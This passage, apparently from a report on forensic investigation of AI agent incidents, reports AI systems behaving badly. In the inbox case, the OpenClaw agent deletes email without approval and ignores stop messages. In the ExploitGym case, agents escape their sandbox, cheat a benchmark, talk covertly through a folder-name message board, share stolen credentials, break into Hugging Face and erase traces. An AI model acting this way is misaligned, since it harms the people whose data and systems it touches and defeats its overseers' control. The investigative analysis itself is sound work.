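The attribution methods described so far start from a log that somebody has already collected. After a real incident, an investigator may have only the computer on which the agent ran. Digital forensics is the recovery of evidence from computers in a way that others can check, including opponents in court. An examination usually has six steps:

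1. Identify the devices, accounts and files that may hold evidence.
2. Preserve them by preventing further changes.
3. Copy the whole disk, including areas that look empty.
4. Calculate a hash, or fingerprint, of the original and the copy. If the two match, the copy is exact.
5. Analyse the copy and leave the original alone.
6. Report the findings, the methods and their limits.

The examiner also keeps a chain of custody, which is a record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did with it. Anyone can recalculate the hash later to confirm that the copy has not changed. But this check cannot detect changes made before the examiner made the copy. If an agent rewrote one of its own files an hour earlier, the copy contains the rewritten version and the hash still matches.

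Agents make several of these steps harder. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that an examiner can keep a stable copy of a disk, but not of a model that its provider may have since updated. An agent also edits its own notes as it works, and the same request can leave different files behind each time.

### How the researchers studied OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline intruder installed on developers' machines, is an open-source personal assistant. People send it requests through services such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and it can send emails, control a browser and run commands. Its harness runs on the user's computer and queries a language model that usually runs elsewhere.

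In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) describe what they believe is the first forensic study of such an assistant. They installed OpenClaw version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Debian Linux. They read the source code to learn where the program might store data, then carried out one action at a time, such as setting up the agent, sending it a voice message, adding a calendar event or starting a sub-agent.

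After each action, the researchers saved an image of the disk and compared it with the previous one. Software listed every file that OpenClaw or the operating system had created, deleted, renamed or altered, and they filtered out ordinary background activity. They opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed. Since only one deliberate action separated each pair of images, they could work out which files that action affected.

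### What the files show

Nearly all of OpenClaw's data was in a hidden folder called `.openclaw` in the user's home directory:

| File or folder | What an examiner can learn |
|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls and results, available reasoning, changes of model, and compaction |
| `openclaw.json` and its backups | The agent's model, permissions and messaging channels, now and earlier |
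| Workspace notes, such as `SOUL.md`, `USER.md` and `MEMORY.md` | The agent's persona, standing instructions and what it had noted about the user |
| `cron/jobs.json` and `cron/runs` | Tasks the agent was due to carry out on a schedule, and when they ran |
| `subagents/runs.json` | Which sub-agents the agent started, and for what task |
| Runtime logs, in a separate temporary folder | Starts and ends of runs and tool calls, connection problems, available tools |

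The session transcript is the richest source. It links each tool call to its result, and for a shell command it may also show how long the command ran and whether it succeeded. If a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes the session from the index but only renames the transcript, so an examiner can still find it.

An examiner can check the transcript against the runtime logs. If a tool call appears in the logs but not in the transcript, somebody may have tampered with the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours when it starts up, so an examiner who restarts it a few days after an incident to see how it works could destroy the logs needed for this check.

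Configuration files change, so the current one may not show what the agent could do when it caused harm. The examiner can use the latest backup saved before the incident to approximate the configuration at that time. Comparing successive backups can also show roughly when a user gave the agent a new permission.

Memory files are harder to date. When the agent reads or edits a note, the transcript records the operation and its content, so an examiner can rebuild earlier versions. If the user edits the note in a text editor, the transcript doesn't record the change.

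The scheduling files help an examiner separate actions that followed a user's message from those that ran on a timer. But a sub-agent's transcript labels the parent agent's request as a message from the "user", so an examiner who read only that transcript could blame a person for an instruction the parent agent wrote. The examiner can avoid this mistake by checking the parent's transcript, which contains the call that started the sub-agent.

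### Five groups of evidence

Gruber and Hilgert sort the evidence into five groups:

| Group | Example from OpenClaw | What the examiner may be unable to recover |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent reasoned | Reasoning text before a tool call | The full reasoning, if the provider supplied only a summary or an encrypted version |
| What the agent was and could do | The model and permissions in `openclaw.json` | The exact system prompt and tool descriptions sent to the model |
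| What the agent knew | A preference saved in `MEMORY.md` | The full context at the moment it acted, and notes changed outside the agent |
| Who communicated with it | A Telegram message with the sender's name, account number and time | Equivalent sender details on some other channels |
| What the agent did | A shell command and its result | Logs more than a day old, and some records of sub-agents |

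The most serious gap is again that OpenClaw does not save the full context. An examiner can estimate it from the transcript, notes and configuration, but any of these may have changed since.

The researchers found that repeating an action under the same conditions did not always produce the same traces. When they asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a line to `HEARTBEAT.md`, a list of things for it to check periodically. Configuration files and folder layouts stayed the same between runs, but the agent's choice of tools and its notes varied. An examiner therefore cannot conclude from an empty list of scheduled jobs that nobody asked for a reminder.

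To see whether the five groups suit other systems, Gruber and Hilgert applied them to published lists of evidence from AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents, and the ChatGPT mobile app, and found that every item fitted. This supports using the groups as a checklist, but the researchers did not examine either system themselves.

### The deletion of a researcher's inbox

AI Investigations, a website for people who investigate AI incidents, reports that on 22 February 2026 OpenClaw deleted much of the email of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. The public facts come mainly from Yue's posts on X and her screenshots.

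Yue was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old email from some accounts when she asked it to check another inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and not to act until she said so. The agent began clearing the inbox anyway. Yue messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she reached the Mac and ended its processes. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a reply in which the agent wrote that it had trashed and archived "hundreds of emails" without her approval.

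Yue wrote that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction". This is plausible, since a summary can easily omit a condition attached to one request. But she has not published the files that would confirm it, and AI Investigations found no published investigation by anyone else.

When someone suggested that other instructions had encouraged the agent to act on its own, Yue replied that she had already deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in its notes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as adding, "Maybe I missed something".

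An examiner with a copy of her disk could test these explanations and two others:

| Possible cause | Where to look | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction removed the instruction to wait | Compaction entries in the transcript | No compaction before the first deletion, or a summary that kept the instruction |
| A leftover note told the agent to be proactive | Workspace notes as they stood that day | No such line in any note that OpenClaw loaded |
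| The agent applied its permission for other accounts to this inbox | Yue's earlier requests and the agent's reasoning | Reasoning that treats this inbox as subject to a separate rule |
| An email contained a hidden instruction | Email text in the tool results | No such instruction in anything the agent read |

No source reports evidence for the last two, but the files could help rule them out. More than one cause may have contributed. For example, a leftover note could have prompted the agent to act once the instruction restraining it was gone.

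The compaction entry is the most important record. According to OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive*, it contains the summary, the size of the context before compaction and the identifier of the first message that OpenClaw kept word for word. Yue's installation very probably wrote these entries, because OpenClaw's documentation labelled 2026.2.25 already lists them and Gruber and Hilgert describe them in the slightly older version they examined.

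The examiner would find Yue's instruction and the first deletion in the transcript, then look for a compaction entry between them. If there is one, the identifier shows whether OpenClaw kept the instruction word for word. If OpenClaw did not keep it, the examiner would read the summary. A summary such as "the user wants old email cleared from her inboxes" would strongly support Yue's account. If the summary instead said "suggest deletions and wait for approval", her account would be wrong, at least for that compaction.

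Even if the instruction is missing from the summary, its loss may not have caused the deletion, because the agent might have ignored it anyway. The examiner could run a but-for test by rerunning the agent on a copy of the inbox, sometimes from the summary OpenClaw wrote and sometimes from the same summary with the instruction restored, and comparing the results.

The agent's failure to stop needs a separate explanation. According to Tom's Hardware, commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop" message. Verkkouutiset's *Metan johtaja liitti tekoälyagentin sähköpostiinsa*, a Finnish news report, quotes her messages as roughly "don't do that" and "stop, OpenClaw". Those messages might not have triggered the built-in response. Gruber and Hilgert also describe a state in which messages wait in a queue, so hers may not have reached the model in time. The transcript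 and logs could show whether they reached it before the later deletions.

Yue's later conversation with the agent altered some of the evidence. When she asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the reply does not refute the compaction account. The agent also said it had added the rule to `MEMORY.md`. An examiner who later opened that file without checking the transcript for the edit might think the rule had been there all along.

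### Collecting perishable evidence first

Examiners traditionally collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. A computer's working memory comes before its disk because it is lost when the power goes off. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order for AI systems, shown here with its application to an agent such as Yue's:

| Order | Evidence | Application to an OpenClaw incident |
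|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the chips running the model | With the provider, and probably gone within moments |
| 2 | The assembled context | Lost unless somebody saved or intercepted it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Available only if somebody was already recording them |
| 4 | Working memory of the computer running the agent | Lost when the user ends the processes |
| 5 | Logs | Deleted after about a day |
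| 6 | Searchable document stores | The index of the agent's notes, which changes as the notes do |
| 7 | Records of the agent's actions, and its memory | Transcripts and notes on the disk |
| 8 | Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | With the developer, unless the model is open |
| 9 | Training data and its history | With the developer |

The order is a guide, and some programs may need exceptions. OpenClaw can remove its record of a sub-agent after 60 minutes, or as soon as the sub-agent finishes, so an examiner should copy that file before the daily logs. Gruber and Hilgert studied only files on disk, not working memory or network traffic, so they tested no method for collecting the first four kinds of evidence.

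Ending the agent's processes, as Yue did, stops the harm but destroys the fourth kind of evidence, the contents of the computer's memory. AI Investigations recommends cutting off the agent's credentials first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and killing it only if those steps fail. Yue reasonably put stopping the deletions first, but if she had been able to withdraw the agent's access to her email from her phone, she could have stopped them without losing that evidence.

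Evidence on disk can also be deleted with age or moved by an update. OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive*, in an edition later than the incident, lists a default of 30 days before the program starts removing old session entries. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that version 2.0 moves transcripts into a database, and OpenClaw's documentation describes a migration that imports the old files and then archives them. An examiner should copy the disk before updating anything, and cannot rely on Gruber and Hilgert's file locations for newer installations.

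### Full, partial and outside access

What an investigator can establish also depends on which parts of the system they can reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels, which they call white-box, grey-box and black-box access. The inbox deletion shows how the evidence differs:

| Access | Who might have it | What they could help establish | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: the model, its training data and its development records | The model's developer | Whether training made the model prone to override such instructions | Yue's local files, unless she shared them |
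| Partial: logs, prompts, tool calls and settings | Yue | Whether compaction removed her instruction | The model's weights and perhaps its full reasoning |
| Outside: inputs, outputs and visible effects | Her email provider | When emails moved to the trash, and through which login | The agent's context and reasoning |

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case of a financial assistant, the developer reaches a conclusion with high confidence, the firm using the assistant with medium confidence, and an outside regulator with low confidence. That ranking suits their case because the cause lies in the training data. In Yue's case, the compaction entry would be on her own disk, so an investigator with partial access could answer the main question better than one with access only to the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun accept that real access is often a mixture of these three levels.

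They also point out that the evidence closest to the harmful act disappears first, and survives only if somebody was already recording it. The most durable evidence, such as weights and training data, usually stays with a developer who may have no duty to share it. People harmed by an agent may therefore arrive too late to collect the short-lived evidence and have no right to see the rest.

### Billing records when little else remains

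*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) lists the evidence an AI system leaves at seven stages of its life, from planning and data collection to everyday use. The list includes records outside the system, such as contracts, audit results and payments. Providers typically keep usage and billing records, which may be the only evidence left when investigators cannot access the model.

If Yue's Mac had failed before anyone copied its disk, the model provider's usage records might still show the time and token count of each request. A sharp fall in input tokens shortly before the first deletion would suggest compaction, but investigators couldn't tell from the records whether the summary kept her instruction. Usage records are therefore a last resort for finding a cause, although they can help confirm when an agent was active.

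Staeves and colleagues suggest starting with conventional records, such as version histories and audit results, because examiners already know how to analyse them. They recommend examining the model itself last, since no reliable forensic method exists for explaining its behaviour. They judge that established techniques can determine what an AI system did, such as OpenClaw's deletion of the emails, but that linking those actions to a user's input requires new techniques.

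### How well these methods have been tested

None of the three studies gives an error rate, meaning how often an examiner using the method would reach a wrong conclusion. Their tests were also quite different:

| Work | Test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gruber and Hilgert | Controlled actions on a test installation | One program version and one operating system; no real incident |
| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | An invented incident used as an illustration | No trial on a set of real investigations |
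| Staeves and colleagues | Evidence from one real crash investigation, sorted into their seven stages | A self-driving car, not a language-model agent |

Gruber and Hilgert's results are strong evidence of where the version of OpenClaw they studied stored its data, because they knew what they had done before taking each disk image. They did not test whether an examiner could work out the cause of a harmful action from those files, or measure how long the evidence lasts in normal use.

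Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as "not a validated standard". Staeves and colleagues applied their model to the US National Transportation Safety Board's published records on a crash involving an Uber test car. All 30 pieces of evidence fitted into the model, and about two thirds of them were policies and procedures. This shows that the model can organise an investigation after the fact, but not that it would help someone find evidence they would otherwise miss.

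Researchers could measure examiners' error rate using the disk images that Gruber and Hilgert's method produces. They could run OpenClaw on many copies of a large inbox, save the full context of each run separately, and use reruns to establish in which runs a lost instruction caused the deletions. Examiners would then try to identify those runs from the disks alone. The proportion they got wrong would show how far to trust the same reasoning about a disk like Yue's.

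## The Hugging Face intrusion reconstructed from outside records

An examiner with Yue's Mac would know from the start whose agent had deleted the emails, but when an agent breaks into somebody else's systems, the victim may not know who runs it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they look for security flaws and exploit them. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident, but Hugging Face had to start its investigation without the agents' transcripts.

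### Where the 17,600 actions came from

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, is a timeline of the attack. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face used two sets of logs to recover about 17,600 actions from between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

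The first set of records came from a code sandbox, an environment for running programs, that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. The agents had taken it over and used it as a base for the attack. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) names the provider as Modal, a cloud computing company. According to OpenAI, the agents controlled one Modal customer's container but did not compromise Modal's own platform. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox while stopping the intrusion.

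The second set, Hugging Face's own, included logs from the machines that process uploaded datasets, from the API (the interface other programs use to access the site) and from pods (the units in which software runs on its servers).

Hugging Face needed both sets because the sandbox had no direct network path to its internal servers. The agents uploaded datasets that made those servers run commands, then collected the output through the API and public datasets. Investigators therefore had no single connection to follow from one end to the other. They had to match each command in the sandbox logs to its effects at Hugging Face. One command might leave these entries:

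| Event | In the sandbox logs | In Hugging Face's logs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a command into a dataset | The command | Nothing |
| The agent uploads the dataset | The upload request | The account, time and dataset |
| A server processes the dataset | Nothing | The processing job and any program it starts |
| The agent collects the output | The download and its contents | A request for the file |

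A replay page that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* gives the exact total as 17,613. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to the same number:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the test environment and setting up a way to send commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for targets |
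| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving into Hugging Face's server clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring its internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data, keeping access and cleaning up |

According to OpenAI, the agents first obtained files from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. About 28 percent of the recovered actions came before that date, and Hugging Face could have learned little about them from its own logs.

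The total is a minimum, because some activity may have left entries in neither set. For example, OpenAI describes agents that sent requests through a public screenshot service and read the answers from the resulting images. Hugging Face's logs might show a visit from the screenshot service with nothing to connect it to the agents.

### Using AI to analyse the logs

Hugging Face first described its analysis on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A system that uses language models to sort security alerts had helped detect the intrusion. The company then gave a log of more than 17,000 events to AI agents, which reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of the usual days.

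The investigators first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, and ran it on their own servers, which also kept stolen credentials inside the company. They used the model to decipher most of the programs and data that the agents had encrypted and split into pieces.

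Decryption is easier to check than a judgement about whether an action was a decoy. A wrong decryption usually produces gibberish, so a readable command is good evidence that the decryption worked. An AI analyst can make errors of judgement, as Raptor did when it linked the Cline attack to Khan. An investigator can estimate the error rate by comparing a random sample of clusters with the raw logs. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the true rate is probably below 1 percent. That could still leave up to 63 mistaken clusters among 6,280, and one of them might concern a crucial step.

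Hugging Face also seems to have revised one of its conclusions. In what appears to be an earlier copy of the summary, which skybrian quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company wrote that the agent had accessed benchmark solutions stored in five datasets. In the copy Schneier quoted on 3 August, the company wrote only that the five datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the benchmarks. The later wording is safer because a file's name is weaker evidence of its contents than the file itself.

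### How the two companies made the connection

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it knew that an autonomous agent had carried it out but not which model the agent used. It suggested either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open model without any. The agents actually ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards that OpenAI had reduced for the test.

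OpenAI did not recognise its own agents in the disclosure either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal research systems. Staff linked the activity to an ExploitGym run and traced a file from an earlier run to an account at an outside storage company that OpenAI does not name. The agents had been using the account to store stolen credentials and attack tools.

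On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files from that account and got in touch again. The two companies then found three matches:

- **Credentials:** Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.
- **Storage account:** the same account had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- **Server name:** so had the name of an OpenAI server that supplied software packages to its test environments.

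None of these three clues would have been conclusive alone. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public places, where other intruders could have found them too. The password or key to the storage account had also leaked before the attack. The server name pointed directly to OpenAI, but an intruder who had hacked that server could have used it to make the attack look like OpenAI's. Together, the clues make a coincidence very unlikely, especially since OpenAI was already investigating its own agents for breaking out of the same test. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, eight days after the last recovered action.

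A mistake at this stage could have had serious consequences. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Schneier argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

### What outsiders found in public

By the time the public learned of the attack, the companies had removed much of the material the agents left online. Boyd Kane, an AI safety researcher with little experience in security, asked the coding agent Codex to look for what remained. He reported the results in August 2026 on LessWrong, a discussion forum.

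After about a day, Codex found a public archive that regularly copied the settings of datasets uploaded to Hugging Face. The archive had kept settings from the attack after the original datasets were gone. Kane gave several reasons for connecting them to the intrusion:

- Three configuration names matched names in Hugging Face's timeline.
- The archive dated that upload to 11 July, during the intrusion.
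- One dataset contained an instruction to fetch a program from OpenAI's package server.
- The name of that program followed a pattern OpenAI had described in a conference talk.

The matching names are particularly good evidence because Hugging Face did not publish its timeline until 27 July. If the archive's dates are reliable, the names were already in the files on 11 July, so a prankster could not have copied them from the timeline. Kane was 99 percent sure that the files belonged to the attack.

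He also acknowledged that these files reveal little about what happened inside OpenAI's package server or Hugging Face's network. They were public only briefly, because somebody took the archive down by 9 August. An investigator who finds such a copy should save it with its address, the time and a digital fingerprint before telling anyone who might remove it.

The security company HiddenLayer found a different part of the evidence. *Dead Drops in Public* (HiddenLayer, 2026) explains that the company's monitoring had detected two public repositories where the agents left tools and stolen data. HiddenLayer listed 544 files and retrieved 510 of them. Hugging Face had also sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where subscribers could still download them.

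The files were uploaded over 8 hours and 36 minutes on 11 and 12 July, about 8 percent of the attack's duration. They include command output, configuration records from Hugging Face's servers and several programs for controlling compromised machines. Much of the rest is encrypted. HiddenLayer found no sign of the methods the agents used to get in, but did not treat this as evidence against Hugging Face's account, because other repositories or channels could have carried that material.

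Hugging Face's systems held an AI agent's transcript, strategy notes and error log from an earlier security evaluation, and the intruding agents stole them. These files could easily mislead an investigator, who might assume that the transcript described the July attack and attribute the earlier agent's reasoning to the intruding agents.

HiddenLayer also found that the intruder had written the same login procedure at least three times and run four processes on one machine for different repositories. Its researchers thought this repetition might come from an agent with a poor memory or from several copies working at once, but they could not tell which from the files. Hugging Face wrote of "the agent" in the singular. Redwood Research, which independently assessed the incident, later counted roughly 1,200 agents. Outside records can be good evidence of what happened to a server and still leave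 investigators badly wrong about how many agents were involved.

Researchers from Parse, Palisade Research and other organisations published the broadest public study, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, on 25 September. They put the number of agents in the attack at 700 and report that agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face, tried to remove traces of their work and searched the company's internal messaging service, Slack, for information about their test. They also published a redacted copy of their evidence so others can check these claims.

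OpenAI's report supports some of the findings in Swarm traces, including that agents reached Hugging Face's internal messaging service. Another apparent match is less certain. Swarm traces found that agents had uploaded vulnerable software images to Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, and OpenAI describes images uploaded to an unnamed storage company. These could be the same files, but an investigator would have to compare the images' fingerprints to find out.

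### Recovered code does not prove that it ran

A program recovered from a public repository shows that somebody prepared an action. The program may have failed, or the agent may never have used it. To establish that it ran, an investigator needs evidence of its effects:

| Evidence | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A program in an uploaded dataset | The agent intended the action | No server processed the dataset, or the program failed |
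| A file that looks like a program's output | The program probably ran | The file came from a test machine or a different program |
| Output containing data found only on the victim's server | Somebody obtained data from that server | Another program obtained it |
| The victim's log of the process, with a matching fingerprint | This program ran on that server | The log does not show whether every command succeeded |

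HiddenLayer's collection contains every kind of evidence except the last. One file holds 55 configuration records from a sweep of a Hugging Face server cluster. The records include detailed internal settings that an agent could not have invented, so they are strong evidence that some program read the cluster's data.

The evidence is weaker for Kane's best-known find, a program that would repeatedly fetch commands from a dataset, run them on a Hugging Face server and send back the results. OpenAI confirms that agents ran a control program on these servers, but the program in its report differs from the one Kane recovered. OpenAI's checked for commands every five seconds and returned results through the same Hugging Face dataset, while Kane's checked every seven seconds and returned them through an outside website. The two may be versions of the same tool, but OpenAI's evidence that one ran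 does not prove that the other did.

The agents also tried to attack OpenAI's own systems. One agent replaced a trusted software image on OpenAI's package server with one it controlled. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any other system had downloaded or run the image. An investigator who had only the altered image might have reported that the agent had taken over every machine that relied on it.

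### Matching records from different parties

Investigators can match an event in one party's records to an event in another's in four main ways:

| What matches | Why it helps | How it can mislead | Example from the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Nearly every log has it | Clocks differ, and unrelated events happen close together | Kane's dataset dates from the days of the attack |
| Credential | Shows which key or account was used | Several agents and the rightful owner may share it | Hugging Face had replaced two credentials that OpenAI found |
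| Request identifier | Normally belongs to one request | Intermediate services may drop or replace it | Could connect an upload to its API entry |
| Distinctive text | Can survive in copies after the original is gone | Agents copy each other's code and file names | Configuration names matched those in the timeline |

Request identifiers usually give the strongest match, but only if both parties keep them. The agents in this case moved data through public datasets and outside websites, so a single identifier was unlikely to stay attached to the data throughout.

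Time is much weaker on a busy service. If unrelated events of the same kind occur at a rate r, and the investigator accepts any match within a window of length w, then:

expected number of false matches = r × w

Suppose a service receives three unrelated uploads a minute, and its clock may be up to 20 seconds ahead of or behind the sandbox's clock. The investigator has to search a 40-second window, which will contain two unrelated uploads on average and has about an 86 percent chance of containing at least one. A match in time alone is therefore almost no evidence that an upload came from the sandbox.

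The investigator can narrow the window by using a few events that can be matched without timestamps, such as uploads with the same request identifier. If these show that the sandbox's clock is four seconds slow, give or take half a second, the window shrinks to one second and the expected number of unrelated uploads falls to 0.05. This works only if the difference between the clocks stays constant, so the matched events should come from different parts of the attack.

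Time zones can create larger errors. The earliest action Hugging Face recovered took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, when it was still the evening of 8 July in San Francisco. An investigator who compared two reports by date alone could mistake one event for two.

Matching the account name as well helps if few people use the account. If only 1 percent of unrelated uploads come from it, the 40-second window contains 0.02 false matches on average instead of two. But many of OpenAI's test environments used the same login for its package server, and one agent shared 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials with others through an unauthorised message board. A matching credential could therefore show that an agent had that credential, but not which agent it was.

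Credentials can also help date files. HiddenLayer found a temporary cloud credential issued at 18:01:45 on 11 July. Any file containing it must be from after that moment, whatever date the agent gave the file. Investigators can use limits like this to check a clock they do not trust.

Unlike times, distinctive text rarely matches by accident, but it often spreads by copying, as Khan's wording did in the Cline attack. OpenAI reports that agents in separate test runs reproduced the same method for reading Hugging Face's files, so identical code could have come from different agents. Investigators need a second kind of match, such as a separate machine's log, to show that the same agent caused both events.

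### When the counterparty sees only a customer

Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but a company may see nothing unusual when an agent uses a customer's own account through a web browser.

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an agent of this kind that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Comet presented itself as an ordinary Google Chrome browser and hid the agent's activity. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer has the same permissions as the customer and does not have to identify itself separately. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of customers' password-protected accounts, but an appeals court suspended the order later that month.

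If Amazon's description is right, its logs of a mistaken purchase might show only the customer's account and a Chrome browser. Very fast clicks or a regular pattern of page visits might suggest an agent, but some people shop quickly and some agents work slowly. To establish whether the customer or the agent placed the order, an investigator would need to match Amazon's order by time and account to the customer's browser history or Perplexity's record of the agent's run.

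## The Hugging Face intrusion reconstructed from the agents' transcripts

Hugging Face's logs could show what the agents did to its servers, but not why they broke in or how they had organised themselves. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, which could explain both, and let three outside researchers read them: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests the abilities and risks of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

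### The researchers' access

The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them data, answers from its staff and about $400,000 worth of free model use, but no payment. Their access had three main limits:

- **Redaction:** OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. It also allowed only 30 word-for-word passages of the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased the rest. They state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.
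- **No queries to the main model:** about 95 percent of the agents ran on the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The researchers could not rerun those agents without a suspect message, so their causal claims rest on what each agent read, wrote and did next.
- **Scope:** they could examine the agents' conduct from 26 June to 13 July, but not OpenAI's safeguards, the models' training or later attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

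Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Two sets of records

The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared OpenAI's package server, which ran a program called Artifactory. They could create folders there and began using the folder names as messages, creating what the researchers call a message board.

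The researchers received about 1.2 million entries from the main board, which contained roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Files account for most of the entries because agents split each file across hundreds or thousands of folder names. The researchers also had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

They needed both sets to follow a message from one agent to another. The board preserved a message's text, but an agent could sign it with any name, and on 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name. The writer's transcript contains the tool call that created the folder, which identifies the author regardless of the signature. The reader's transcript contains the folder's name in a tool result, followed by the reader's reasoning and next action.

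A message that appeared in an agent's tool result may have had no effect on the agent. By the evening of 9 July, the list of top-level messages had reached 14 megabytes, and an agent that loaded it might have used only a line or two. When the researchers identified which agents had read important messages, they counted a message as read only if the agent responded to it in some meaningful way.

### Impossible tasks and a shared channel

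In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to obtain a flag, a secret string that proves it broke in. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into this way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. That is strong evidence that agents went there because their tasks were hopeless, although very hard tasks may differ from the others in ways besides difficulty.

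One agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841, had an impossible task because the program discarded the flawed code's output before anything could use it. While looking for another way to get the flag, the agent noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory and that other agents were using the same copy of Artifactory. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it created a folder and used the folder's name to ask for ideas. Other agents found the folder while exploring Artifactory, and 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours.

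OpenAI dates the first message written as a folder name to 16:01, seven hours earlier. Wijk and colleagues write that PHASEONE10841 had been creating test folders for about seven hours before it used one to ask for help. The two accounts may describe the same agent. Artifactory's log would record a test and a message in the same way, so an investigator would need the agent's reasoning to tell them apart.

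Within an hour of the first message, another agent posted that flags could be calculated from published information. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents had developed this universal cheat within four hours. As the researchers understand it, any agent could then have passed by submitting its calculated flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly believed that the scorer, the program that graded them, would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They therefore kept looking for a way to make their cheating appear legitimate, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

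Much of what followed probably would not have happened without this false belief. Nobody has reported testing this by giving the same agents a correct description of the scorer.

### From a request for credentials to the first stolen file

On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a Hugging Face dataset that recorded another model's attempts at CyberGym, a similar benchmark. The dataset's owner had to approve each request for access, so the agent asked the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. The next handoffs went as follows:

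| Time (UTC) | Message | Reader | What the reader did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from about 08:00 | PHASEONE10841's request for credentials | Several agents | Searched for credentials |
| By 10 July, 09:40 | An assignment, probably from MARB051 | 38148c | Found working credentials on the internet and posted them |
| 10 July, from 09:41 | The credentials | Other agents | Tried to open accounts and get into private datasets |
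| 11 July, after 04:38 | 38148c's report that a dataset it had uploaded made a Hugging Face server return the server's own files | CURRENT | Repeated the attack and posted its version |
| 11 July, early morning | The confirmed result | MARB051 | Left its work on the scorer, posted an alert and set up a place on the board for the attack |
| 11 July, from about 06:00 | CURRENT's version and probably MARB051's alert | Many agents | Downloaded private datasets and looked for deeper access |

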